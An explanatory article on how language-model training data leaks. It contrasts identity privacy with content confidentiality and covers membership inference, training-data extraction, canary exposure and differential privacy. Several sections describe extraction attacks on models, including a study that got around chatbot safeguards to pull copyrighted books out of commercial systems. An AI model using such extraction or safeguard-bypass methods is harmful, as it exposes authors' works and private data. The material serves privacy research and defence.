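# Identity privacy and content confidentiality in AI training data, unlearning and monitoring logs

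## What is the difference between hiding who supplied data and hiding what it says?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, some of it private. Companies adapt models to their own emails and reports, hospitals adapt them to patients' notes, and chatbot providers keep conversations to look for misuse. Protecting such data can mean two things. Identity privacy hides who supplied a piece of data, whom it is about, or whether a developer used a given person's data at all. Content confidentiality hides what the data says, whoever supplied it. Both are called "privacy" in everyday speech and in much of the research, but a technique that achieves one may not achieve the other.

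A dataset consists of records, each a unit of data such as an email, a document or a conversation. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The parameters mostly encode general information, such as grammar or facts that thousands of texts repeat, but sometimes they encode a particular passage. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes memorization as a model giving unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the parameters encode information about it. A model may have memorized a passage even if no prompt reliably makes it produce that passage.

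Any guarantee about training data also needs a privacy unit, which is the data whose presence or absence the guarantee hides. The unit can be a short sequence of tokens, a document, or everything from one user.

### Twelve emails and one temperature

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer bakes a ceramic coating at 1,140 °C. Its competitors know the process but not the temperature. Twelve employees have each written one email that mentions the figure. For example, an engineer books furnace time, a buyer asks a colleague which sensors would survive that temperature, and a technician complains that the furnace keeps drifting below it. The company trains a model on its email archive and then lets outsiders query the model. There are four possible outcomes.

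| Outcome | What an outsider can learn | A step that could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and temperature both hidden | Neither the figure nor who wrote about it | Leave all twelve emails out of training |
| Only the authors hidden | The coating bakes at 1,140 °C | Strip names and signatures, keep the figure |
| Only the temperature hidden | Which employees wrote about the furnace | Blank out the figure, keep the names |
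| Neither hidden | The figure and the names | Train on the emails as they stand |

If only the authors' names are hidden, no employee is worse off, but the company's secret temperature is revealed. Hiding the temperature instead protects the company's advantage, but the technician who complained may have to answer for the complaint.

Now suppose the company picks the single email as its privacy unit, and trains the model so that nobody can tell whether any one email was in the data. Removing the technician's email barely changes what the model learns about the furnace, because eleven other emails contain the same figure. The training therefore hides whether the technician's email was used, but it doesn't keep the figure secret. The repetition also makes the model more likely to memorize the figure. Making the employee the privacy unit wouldn't help, because each employee wrote only one of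 the emails. To protect the figure, the unit would have to cover all twelve emails.

Statisticians who publish tables of personal data have long known a version of this problem. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) distinguishes identity disclosure (finding out whose entry this is), attribute disclosure (finding out a person's confidential value, such as income) and membership disclosure (finding out that someone's data went into the result). Identity and membership disclosure are failures of identity privacy. Attribute disclosure is closer to a failure of content confidentiality, although it still reveals a fact about a person, whereas confidential content can also be something like a furnace temperature.

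K-anonymity, a classic safeguard for tables, makes each person in a table indistinguishable from at least k−1 others. *A-COMPASS* (2026), a paper on anonymity in such tables, describes the "homogeneity attack" on it. If everyone in a group of indistinguishable people has the same sensitive value, an attacker who knows that a person belongs to the group also knows that person's value. Twelve emails with the names removed form such a group, so a reader can learn the temperature without identifying any author. The usual fix, l-diversity, requires several different sensitive values within each group. To meet that requirement, the manufacturer would have to add emails with wrong temperatures.

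### Secrets that many people share

The same pattern occurs in ordinary conversation. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children. Later, in a conversation without Alice, he tells Charlie that she is getting divorced. If a developer deletes every message Alice wrote, Bob's question about custody remains, and a reader who knows when such questions come up can guess the rest. If the developer deletes the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, Bob's message to Charlie still states that Alice is getting divorced.

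A promise to protect all the data Alice supplied does not protect data about Alice that other people supplied. Researchers now call this interdependent privacy, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models handle information that involves several people at once. Brown and colleagues found an example in the published emails of Enron, the failed American energy company, where an employee had sent a colleague his wife's social security number to set up insurance. His wife did not work at Enron, so deleting everything she had written would not have removed her number.

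Their other examples involve larger groups. Employees may share a company credit card number many times, but it stays private from everyone outside the company. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of legal and financial documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published. A model trained on their emails could have memorized the subject of the investigation or the names of suspects. Removing duplicates from the training data would not reliably prevent this, because the journalists' messages referred to the same thing without being copies of one another.

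Brown and colleagues argue that no value of k supports a rule that information known to k or more people is no longer secret. Such a rule often works for text from the open web, where a phrase on thousands of pages is probably public, but it fails for closed groups. One person confides in a few friends, another tells the same thing to a large support group, and companies and governments routinely share sensitive information with thousands of staff. If k is 13, the furnace temperature stops being secret when a thirteenth employee learns it, even though no competitor knows any more than before. If k is set above 300 to cover the journalists, a rumour that a whole village has heard counts as confidential. The temperature is secret because the people who know it are not supposed to pass it on and so far have not, which a head count does not measure. Counting occurrences in a dataset is even worse,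 since one talkative employee can produce fifty of them.

The Panama Papers also show that the two protections can end at different times. The journalists' findings needed no protection after publication, but as Brown and colleagues point out, the identities of their sources should stay secret essentially forever.

The manufacturer and Alice both need what Brown and colleagues call "secret-level" protection, which means that removing a given piece of private information everywhere it occurs in the data would hardly change the result of training. The researchers regard this as an ideal and doubt that anyone can reach it. Someone would first have to define where each secret begins and ends, and Bob's question about custody shows how hard that is.

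### Why confidentiality needs separate treatment

In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) attempt something like this for secrets that occupy a definite stretch of text. They call their goal confidentiality. Differential privacy, the leading formal method in the field, mathematically limits how much one privacy unit can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. Zhao, Li and Wang give three reasons for distinguishing confidentiality from differential privacy.

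Most of an email is not confidential. The secret in the technician's message may be a four-character temperature, while the rest is three paragraphs about the shift rota. Differential privacy protects all of it equally, and that protection lowers the model's quality.

Another reason is that usually only the content needs hiding, not the fact that it exists. In the sentence "My SSN is 123-45-6789", the number has to stay hidden, but it does little harm if people learn that somebody once typed a social security number into a chatbot. Every competitor already knows that the manufacturer has a furnace and that it runs at some temperature. Suppose a program blanks out every secret figure before training. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, which compares training on the secret with training on a blank in its place, the program gives perfect confidentiality. But it gives no meaningful differential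 privacy, because the records themselves are still in the data.

Finally, the same secret can appear in many records, as the temperature does, which makes the content harder to protect than any one record.

Differential privacy protects more than the manufacturer needs because secrets are sparse and their existence is often harmless, but it may protect less than the manufacturer needs because secrets recur. Zhao and colleagues note that when a secret sits in a single record, differential privacy for that record already implies confidentiality for the secret. The main reason for a separate concept is therefore recurrence if the concern is leakage, and sparsity if the concern is the quality of the model. Zhao and colleagues' approach also requires marking the secret in the text, at least approximately, which is feasible for a number with a known format but much harder for Alice's divorce.

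### Where identity and content overlap

In medical records the two goals are hard to separate, because what a note says can show whom it is about. American hospitals may share patients' notes after de-identification, which removes names and other identifying details. The "Safe Harbor" rule of the health privacy law HIPAA requires them to remove 18 categories of information. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a note with the birth date and postcode blacked out that still records that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area.

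They then tried this at scale, on 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. A standard program removed the identifiers, and the researchers trained a small language model to predict six attributes from what was left: sex, borough, year and month of the note, average income of the area, and type of insurance. They looked up patients with matching attributes in a database and picked one at random. At its best, the method found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common values. A model given only the diagnosis scored 58.6 at predicting the borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the whole de-identified note it scored 78.4, not far below the 82.8 it scored with the identifiers left in.

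Jiang and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the distinction between identifiers and content "collapses". The diagnosis alone was a weak clue, and most of the signal came from other details in the notes. The attack also assumed a database of the complete patient population, although an attacker who knew more about the patients could have done better than a random pick. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn against believing that AI can infer "everything from everything", and against giving up on categories of data because of that belief. Any such collapse is also limited to text about people, since the figure 1,140 °C does not point to any of the twelve employees.

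A patient's name can also reveal what their records say. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes with the identifiers left in. They gave it details an appointment reminder might show (the patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and practice) and had it write a clinical note. When the generated notes referred to the condition, the score for distinguishing patients who had had an abortion from those who had not was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For HIV the score was 0.82. The scores were clearly lower for similar patients whose notes the model had never seen, so the model was not just guessing from age and sex. The researchers also counted paraphrased disclosures, some of which a check for copied sentences would have missed.

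With patient records like these, an identity measure can protect content. The harm comes from linking a person to a diagnosis, and removing names before training would at least weaken that link. The patient is also a natural privacy unit. Doctors copy text from one note to the next, and 37.5% of the memorized passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient occurred in several of that patient's notes. To cover the copies, a measure would have to hide everything about the patient rather than a single note. The manufacturer has no such link to remove, and the only natural unit that contains its secret is the whole company.

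### Contextual integrity

Alice told Bob about her divorce herself, so she did not want it hidden from everybody. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), an article about surveillance in public places, proposed a view of privacy that accounts for this. On this view, privacy depends on who may learn what in which setting, and people violate it when they gather or pass on information against the norms of the setting it came from.

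Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, states the theory more fully. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, which is different from secrecy or collecting as little as possible. Judging a flow requires specifying five things: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", which is the condition under which the information passes. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor in confidence breaks no norm, but a doctor who sells the same description to an advertiser does, because the recipient and the condition have changed. The theory also explains why people object when a court puts its paper records online. The records were already public, but only to someone who went to the courthouse.

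Of these five parameters, identity privacy conceals the sender or the subject, and content confidentiality conceals the information. Neither covers the recipient or the condition, which distinguish Alice telling Bob from a chatbot telling a stranger. The parameters fit company secrets less well, because Nissenbaum writes about personal information, and a furnace temperature has no subject in her sense. Brown and colleagues extend the idea to such secrets by treating a non-disclosure agreement as one of the things that define the context.

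The theory has become popular in AI research, but not always in a form its supporters recognise. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine works that apply it to language models. By its count, eight replaced the question of whether information flows appropriately with a simpler one, such as whether sensitive data leaked, whether the system shared as little as possible, or whether it complied with a statute. This matters because a filter that blocks the category "health" would stop a patient from telling a doctor about a symptom but let the furnace temperature through.

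Models are not yet reliable judges of what is appropriate to disclose. According to the survey of earlier tests in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), larger models and deeper reasoning do not solve the problem of workplace assistants disclosing information inappropriately when they answer from company documents. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) see similar limits in the available tools, though they discuss what users type into chatbots, not training data. In one of their examples, an employee uses an outside company's model on confidential documents. Software that removes names and other recognisable identifiers could still leave the company's information exposed. Contextual integrity would suit this case in principle, but it remains hard to turn into a working tool. They recommend separate systems for uses with very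 different privacy needs.

Brown and colleagues go further and argue that developers should train general models only on text that its writers meant for the public. That would exclude a great deal of useful data, including much that anyone can already read online. They do allow a developer to train a model on public text and then adapt it to one user's private data, for that user alone. The same reasoning would allow the manufacturer to train a model on the twelve emails for the twelve people who wrote them. The model could then output 1,140 °C without revealing anything new, as long as nobody else could query it.

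## When a model repeats its training text, what has leaked?

Suppose a competitor gets the technician's email about the drifting furnace. The competitor can already read the temperature in the email, so it can learn from the manufacturer's model only whether the company trained the model on that email. Another firm has none of the emails and types "The coating bakes at" into the model. If the model continues with "1,140 °C", this firm learns the secret, but not who wrote about it or how many emails contain it.

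Researchers measure leakage from training data in these same two ways. Membership inference tests whether a text the tester already has was in a model's training data. It threatens identity privacy because it can show that a developer used somebody's record. Extraction means getting a model to output training text. It threatens content confidentiality because the tester, starting with only a prompt, obtains text that somebody else wrote.

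Membership can sometimes reveal content as well. Brown and colleagues mention clinical models, where a person's presence in the training data could reveal an illness. If a hospital trains a model only on the notes of HIV patients, anyone who knows this and can show that a man's note was among them learns his diagnosis, even if the model never outputs a word of the note.

### Testing for a known text

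Training on a text makes it more probable under the model, so its loss should be lower. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives to the text's tokens. The simplest membership test calls a text a member of the training data if its loss falls below some threshold. The test's true positive rate is the share of members it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. A higher threshold raises both. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

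A plain loss test can mislead because some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on them. A nursery rhyme, for example, has a low loss in almost any English model. Stronger attacks correct for this with reference models. The tester trains many models of the same design on random halves of a pool of texts, so each text is in the training data of some models but not others. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest methods, then checks which group's losses on the text are more like the target model's.

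Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on a larger scale than anyone had before. They trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on pools of up to 100 million web texts, and used 128 reference models per attack. When the target model had seen each text once, as is common in large training runs, and the amount of text followed a standard recommendation for its size, the highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model gave only 0.553. Training on less text or making more passes over it could help the attacker. A model with 140 million parameters gave 0.753 after a single pass over about a million texts, roughly a seventh of the recommended amount. Two passes over half the data gave 0.744, compared with 0.620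 for one pass over all of it, and in another model the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

A company that fine-tunes a model on a small email archive may well train on it several times, so its employees are probably more exposed than the writers of web pages. The question is open for the largest commercial models, since an outsider cannot train 128 copies of one.

Tests without reference models do worse, and some of their reported successes come from the choice of non-members. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used two families of models with public training data and an index that counts how often any sentence occurs in that data. The members were sentences from six novels. Nik Khah made most of the non-members by replacing one word of a sentence with a near-synonym and checking that the result did not occur in the data. The plain loss test scored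 an AUC of 0.60. The model assigned the original a higher probability than the edited version in over 90% of pairs, but the margin was about the same whether the original had occurred once or a hundred times, so the difference reflected the novelist's choice of words and not memorization. With a set of famous lines as members, the AUC was 0.83 against edited lines and 0.94 against newly composed prose.

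### Getting the text out

Researchers usually measure extraction by giving the model the first half (the prefix) of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the second half (the suffix) word for word. The test imitates someone who has only the prefix, so the researchers use the suffix only to check the output.

A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to different continuations. Researchers therefore often calculate the probability of the exact suffix, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

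p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Such products shrink quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the model would produce it about once in 200 tries. Ordinary text that the model has never seen has a far lower probability.

A model can output text that matches its training data without having memorized it. A chatbot that obeys "Repeat after me" will reproduce even a sentence it never trained on. Short matches can also arise because the words are predictable. The field's standard minimum length for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared shorter and longer matches using 5,000 Wikipedia passages that the model OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000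 from entries that appeared after its training. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones exactly, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from text that turned out to have been in the training data.

The same researchers distinguished what a model has memorized from what anyone could extract from it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, they compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B assigned to passages from the book and from a newer novel by the same author. Passages covering 68.5% of the book scored higher than anything in the newer novel, which is good evidence of memorization. But only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 tries. Some memorized passages had probabilities near 10⁻²¹, so producing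 one at a thousand tries per second would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

The 12.3% is the figure that matters for content confidentiality. Only someone who already has the book and can calculate its probability can detect the rest of the memorized text, and that person learns that the book was in the training data. This is a membership result, even though the researchers used an extraction method.

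Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 texts LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data were in it, but none of the 713 was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. So an attacker can often tell that a developer used a text without being able to recover any of it. A failed extraction also doesn't show that a text was absent from training, because a model memorizes only some of its data.

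A successful extraction shows that the text, or something very like it, was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models retrained after memorized sequences were removed could still complete some of them, often because of near-copies in the data. Extraction is therefore weak evidence of which record the text came from.

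Real attackers have no copy of the training data to check outputs against. If the model outputs a furnace temperature, the competitor still has to work out whether it is the true one. Brown and colleagues describe how attackers can combine the two methods, generating a large amount of text and then using membership scores to pick out the pieces that probably come from the training data. Against the early language model GPT-2, this recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. Any count of extracted text is a minimum, because attackers can find more by making more queries. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that the amount of distinct memorized text kept growing almost in proportion to the number of queries, even after several hundred billion tokens of output.

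### The exposure of a planted secret

Some leaks are too faint to appear in a model's output. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure that can detect them. The tester plants a random secret, called a canary, in the training data, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks every number that could have stood there by the probability the model gives it. The exposure of the secret is

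exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 10⁹ nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10 = 19.9. A number in the middle of the list, where an unplanted one would typically fall, has an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

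In Carlini and colleagues' experiment, the planted number was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. But the planted number began with 2, and the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. Someone who simply let the model finish the sentence would therefore not have seen the planted number, although a more careful search could find it.

Suppose competitors know that the process needs a furnace temperature between 900 and 1,530 °C and that a difference of 10 °C matters. That leaves 64 candidates, so the maximum exposure is 6. Without the model, a competitor who tries them in random order needs about 32 trial firings on average. If the model ranks the correct temperature, 1,140 °C, fourth, the exposure is 6 − 2 = 4 and a competitor who follows the ranking needs four firings. The company has then lost most of its advantage, although the model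 may never have output the temperature and the competitor does not know which employees wrote about it.

Exposure therefore tests content confidentiality with only a list of possible answers, and doesn't require the original text or a successful extraction. Researchers still use it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of models adapted to new data, applies the same formula to planted codes because it can detect small increases in probability even when the model's outputs show no sign of memorization.

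### What repetition does

Repetition makes extraction easier. In a translation model that Carlini and colleagues tested, inserting a canary once made it about 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four insertions the model had memorized it completely. But a secret's share of the data also matters. When the researchers planted canaries among more than a billion training sequences for Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, even 10,000 insertions raised the exposure only to 10. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reports that models rarely regenerate a sequence unless it occurs many times in their data, and that extra training passes multiply the effect at every level of duplication.

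Repetition's effect on membership inference depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is whether a text was in the data at all, in any number of copies, repetition should help. The same 2022 study found that membership scores succeeded mostly on heavily duplicated sequences. Nik Khah's exact counts suggest that repetition helps a plain loss test only at very high copy counts. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. It rose to 0.83 only for the famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. There were only twelve of these lines, and people quote them everywhere, so their score may reflect fame as much as the number of copies in this dataset.

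The technician, by contrast, wants to know whether anyone can tell that the twelfth email is in the data, given that the other eleven are there anyway. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* by training models under four conditions: with a record and similar ones, with the record alone, with only the similar ones, and with neither. Comparing pairs of conditions shows how well a tester can detect the record by itself, the similar records by themselves, and the record when the similar ones are already present. The table gives the AUC for each comparison.

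| Model and data | Record alone | Similar records alone | Record added to similar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, near-copies of news articles | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Language model, paraphrases of news texts | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Text classifier, the same paraphrases | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Image classifier, near-copies of pictures | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Repetition made single records harder to detect, but the size of the effect depended on the kind of model. A classifier only has to learn which label goes with a text or picture, and it can learn that just as well from similar records, so the addition of one more record was almost undetectable. A language model learns to predict the exact sequence of words, so near-copies made an article only somewhat harder to detect, and paraphrases did not make a text any harder to detect.

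The near-copies also made the usual kind of membership test unreliable. Liu and colleagues set a threshold that should have produced false alarms for 1% of non-members. When the training data contained near-copies of an article but not the article itself, the test classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who uses membership scores as evidence in a copyright dispute or to grade unlearning. Paraphrases caused far fewer false alarms in the same setting, at a rate of 10% where the researchers expected 5%.

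Their results also show that a low membership score does not mean the content is confidential. In the news experiment, the copies partly concealed the individual article, reducing the tester's ability to detect it from 0.87 to 0.75. But they also made what the articles had in common easier to see, and the group's presence was detectable with an AUC of 0.98.

The manufacturer's twelve emails share a temperature but hardly any wording, so they resemble the paraphrases more than the near-copies. If the result carries over, the eleven colleagues' emails would do little to hide the technician's email from someone who has a copy of it, but they would still give the model eleven more chances to learn the temperature. It is less certain how many chances the model needs, because most experiments on repetition copy a string exactly and do not restate a fact in different sentences.

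### Books from open and commercial models

The most extensive extractions so far are of published books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of every suffix. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from, but memorization varied widely between books. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of the book, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 0.38% of the book. Starting from the first few words of *Harry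 Potter*, the researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

One of their control experiments shows that extracting a passage can reveal little about where the model learned it. They tested whether Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, could complete passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It did so in four places. All four were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned elsewhere. A tester who saw only the output might have concluded that the book was in the training data.

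Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, showed that these can fail. In August and September 2025 they gave four systems a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 first. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and a novel from July 2025, which the models were very unlikely to have trained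 on, yielded nothing.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% measures what the system would output under this procedure. The parameters may hold much more.

These numbers show that models can store and release very long texts, but they are a poor guide to private emails. The researchers mostly chose famous books, which people quote constantly and which have many copies online. An email that occurs once in a company's archive is closer to *Sandman Slim* in this respect, although the archive is far smaller than the web and the company may train on it repeatedly. The results also don't bear on identity privacy, because *Harry Potter*'s author is already publicly known.

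*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a more dramatic claim, which is disputed. It describes training GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further on some of an author's books, then prompting them with plot summaries of books left out of that training. The study reports that the outputs covered up to 85–90% of a book's words. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words and pools them from 100 attempts at each excerpt, which together produce roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains. The summaries could also have supplied phrases from the book. Cooper co-authored both book studies above and has a stake in how the field measures extraction, but the objection to five-word matches is consistent with the Wikipedia experiment. Cooper accepts that the study's longest unbroken passages, some of them hundreds of words long, are real extractions.

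Even if the 85–90% figure were right, it would only concern wording. The summaries in the prompts were about half as long as the excerpts and already told the model what happened in them, and a test can't show that a model leaks a secret if the prompt already contains it. Reproducing the wording may still matter for copyright, which protects an author's expression.

### Facts in new words

Tests for exact wording can completely miss a leak of content. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, they recovered 0% of the text, but the model wrote pages in which Ser Waymar, a character from the opening chapter, fights pale creatures armed with swords of ice. The researchers noticed such retellings in all the systems they tested. They rightly left them out of the count because they were measuring the extraction of text, and they did not measure how much of the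 plot the systems reproduced. The model could also have learned the plot from reviews and fan sites. But if the novel had been a confidential document, readers would have learned some of its contents even though the measured score was 0%.

The furnace temperature is an even harder case because it takes up only a few tokens. A test that requires 50 matching tokens cannot count it as a leak unless the model also reproduces the surrounding sentences, so a model that answers a question about the coating with "roughly 1,140 degrees" would pass. Lowering the minimum length brings back the false positives of the Wikipedia experiment, since a model might guess a plausible temperature from general knowledge of ceramics. The tester needs a comparison, such as exposure, which ranks the true figure against the other 63.

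This works less well for a fact such as Alice's divorce. With only two candidates, that she is getting divorced or that she is not, the maximum exposure is 1, and a model that had learned nothing about her would reach it half the time. Ronaghi and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of clinical models by comparing many patients who had a condition with many who did not. Their test also detected paraphrased disclosures. A similar comparison for divorce could show how often the model reveals such facts, but not whether it had learned about Alice's divorce or guessed it.

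## What does differential privacy guarantee when many records hold the same secret?

A leakage test finds only the leaks that its designers look for. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one privacy unit can affect the trained model, and this limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. If the unit is a single email, the limit fully applies to each email, but how well it protects the furnace temperature depends on how many emails contain it.

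### The definition

Training involves chance, so training twice on the same records gives two slightly different models. Each dataset therefore leads to a probability distribution over possible models. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single privacy unit. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

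Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S can be any outcome an attacker might hope for, such as all the models that complete "The coating bakes at" with "1,140 °C". The inequality compares the probability of that outcome after training on D with its probability after training on D′. The largest permitted ratio between the two is e^ε, where e is about 2.718. If ε is 0.1, one unit can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, the ratio is about 2.7, and if ε is 10, it is about 22,000. The small number δ allows for rare outcomes that exceed the ratio. Carlini and colleagues describe an ε of 1, with δ below one divided by the size of the dataset, as a strong guarantee.

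Papers use two definitions of datasets that differ in one unit. Under "add-or-remove" adjacency, one dataset has an extra record. Under "replace-one" adjacency, the datasets are the same size but one record differs, such as an email that gives a different temperature. Replacing a record takes two steps under the first definition (removing the old one and adding the new one) and one under the second, so the same ε can mean different things in different papers.

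### Training with clipping and noise

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample. The program picks a random batch of records. Every record has the same small chance of selection.
2. Clip. For each record separately, the program calculates the gradient g, a list of numbers showing how the record's loss would change with each of the model's parameters. If the length of this list, ‖g‖, is greater than a limit C, the program shrinks it to C by computing g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
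3. Add noise. The program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the total, and divides by the batch size.
4. Update. The program changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then draws a new batch.

Suppose C is 1 and the technician's email, full of unusual words, has a gradient of length 4. The program divides the gradient by 4, so the email can shift the total by at most 1, whatever it contains, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Random sampling adds protection because an attacker doesn't know which batches included the email. Each step still leaks a little information, so the developer uses a program called a privacy accountant to calculate the overall ε and δ. Other things being equal, more noise gives a smaller ε and a less accurate model.

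The guarantee applies to the finished parameters. Any later use of the model counts as "post-processing" and cannot weaken the guarantee, however many prompts the model answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that this protects against someone who holds the parameters, although many deployed models expose only their outputs. If the manufacturer exposes only outputs, it would give up accuracy and use more computing time to protect against a stronger attacker than it faces.

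### Sequences, documents and users

The definition lets the developer choose the unit. Many developers choose the sequence, a stretch of text of fixed length, because training programs already cut text into such pieces. A long report occupies several sequences, so the guarantee for the whole report is weaker than the stated ε. If the unit is the document, the guarantee covers the whole report but not a second report by the same person. If the unit is the user, neighbouring datasets differ in everything one person contributed. One version of DP-SGD for this case samples users instead of records, averages the gradients of several records from each user, and clips each user's average.

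The choice matters most when people contribute unequal amounts. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used for training, the median sender had two records, the average was 13.2 and the maximum was 5,049. A guarantee for single emails would give the most prolific sender almost no protection, though it would still give the median sender some.

Protecting whole users reduces a model's accuracy. Chua and colleagues adapted a small version of GPT-2 to the Enron emails, using up to ten emails per sender, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. Perplexity was 19.5 without differential privacy, 28.5 with a user-level ε of 8, and 35.2 with an ε of 1.

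### From one record to twelve

Suppose k emails contain the secret temperature. Call the real archive D₀. Replace the figure in one email to get D₁, then in a second email to get D₂, and so on until all k emails contain some other figure. Each archive in this chain is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies to every link. With δ set to 0 for simplicity,

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D_k) ∈ S]

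The guarantee for a secret held in k records is therefore only e^(kε), a result called group privacy. If δ is not 0, it also grows, to δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). For twelve records and an ε of 1, that is about 95,000 times the original δ.

The chain argument also works for other versions of differential privacy, including the one in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups* (Fitzsimons, 2026). That paper shows how to publish counts of people so that members of larger groups get stronger protection. The title refers to identity privacy, because a larger group can better hide who its members are, but a secret that all the members share gets weaker protection as the group grows.

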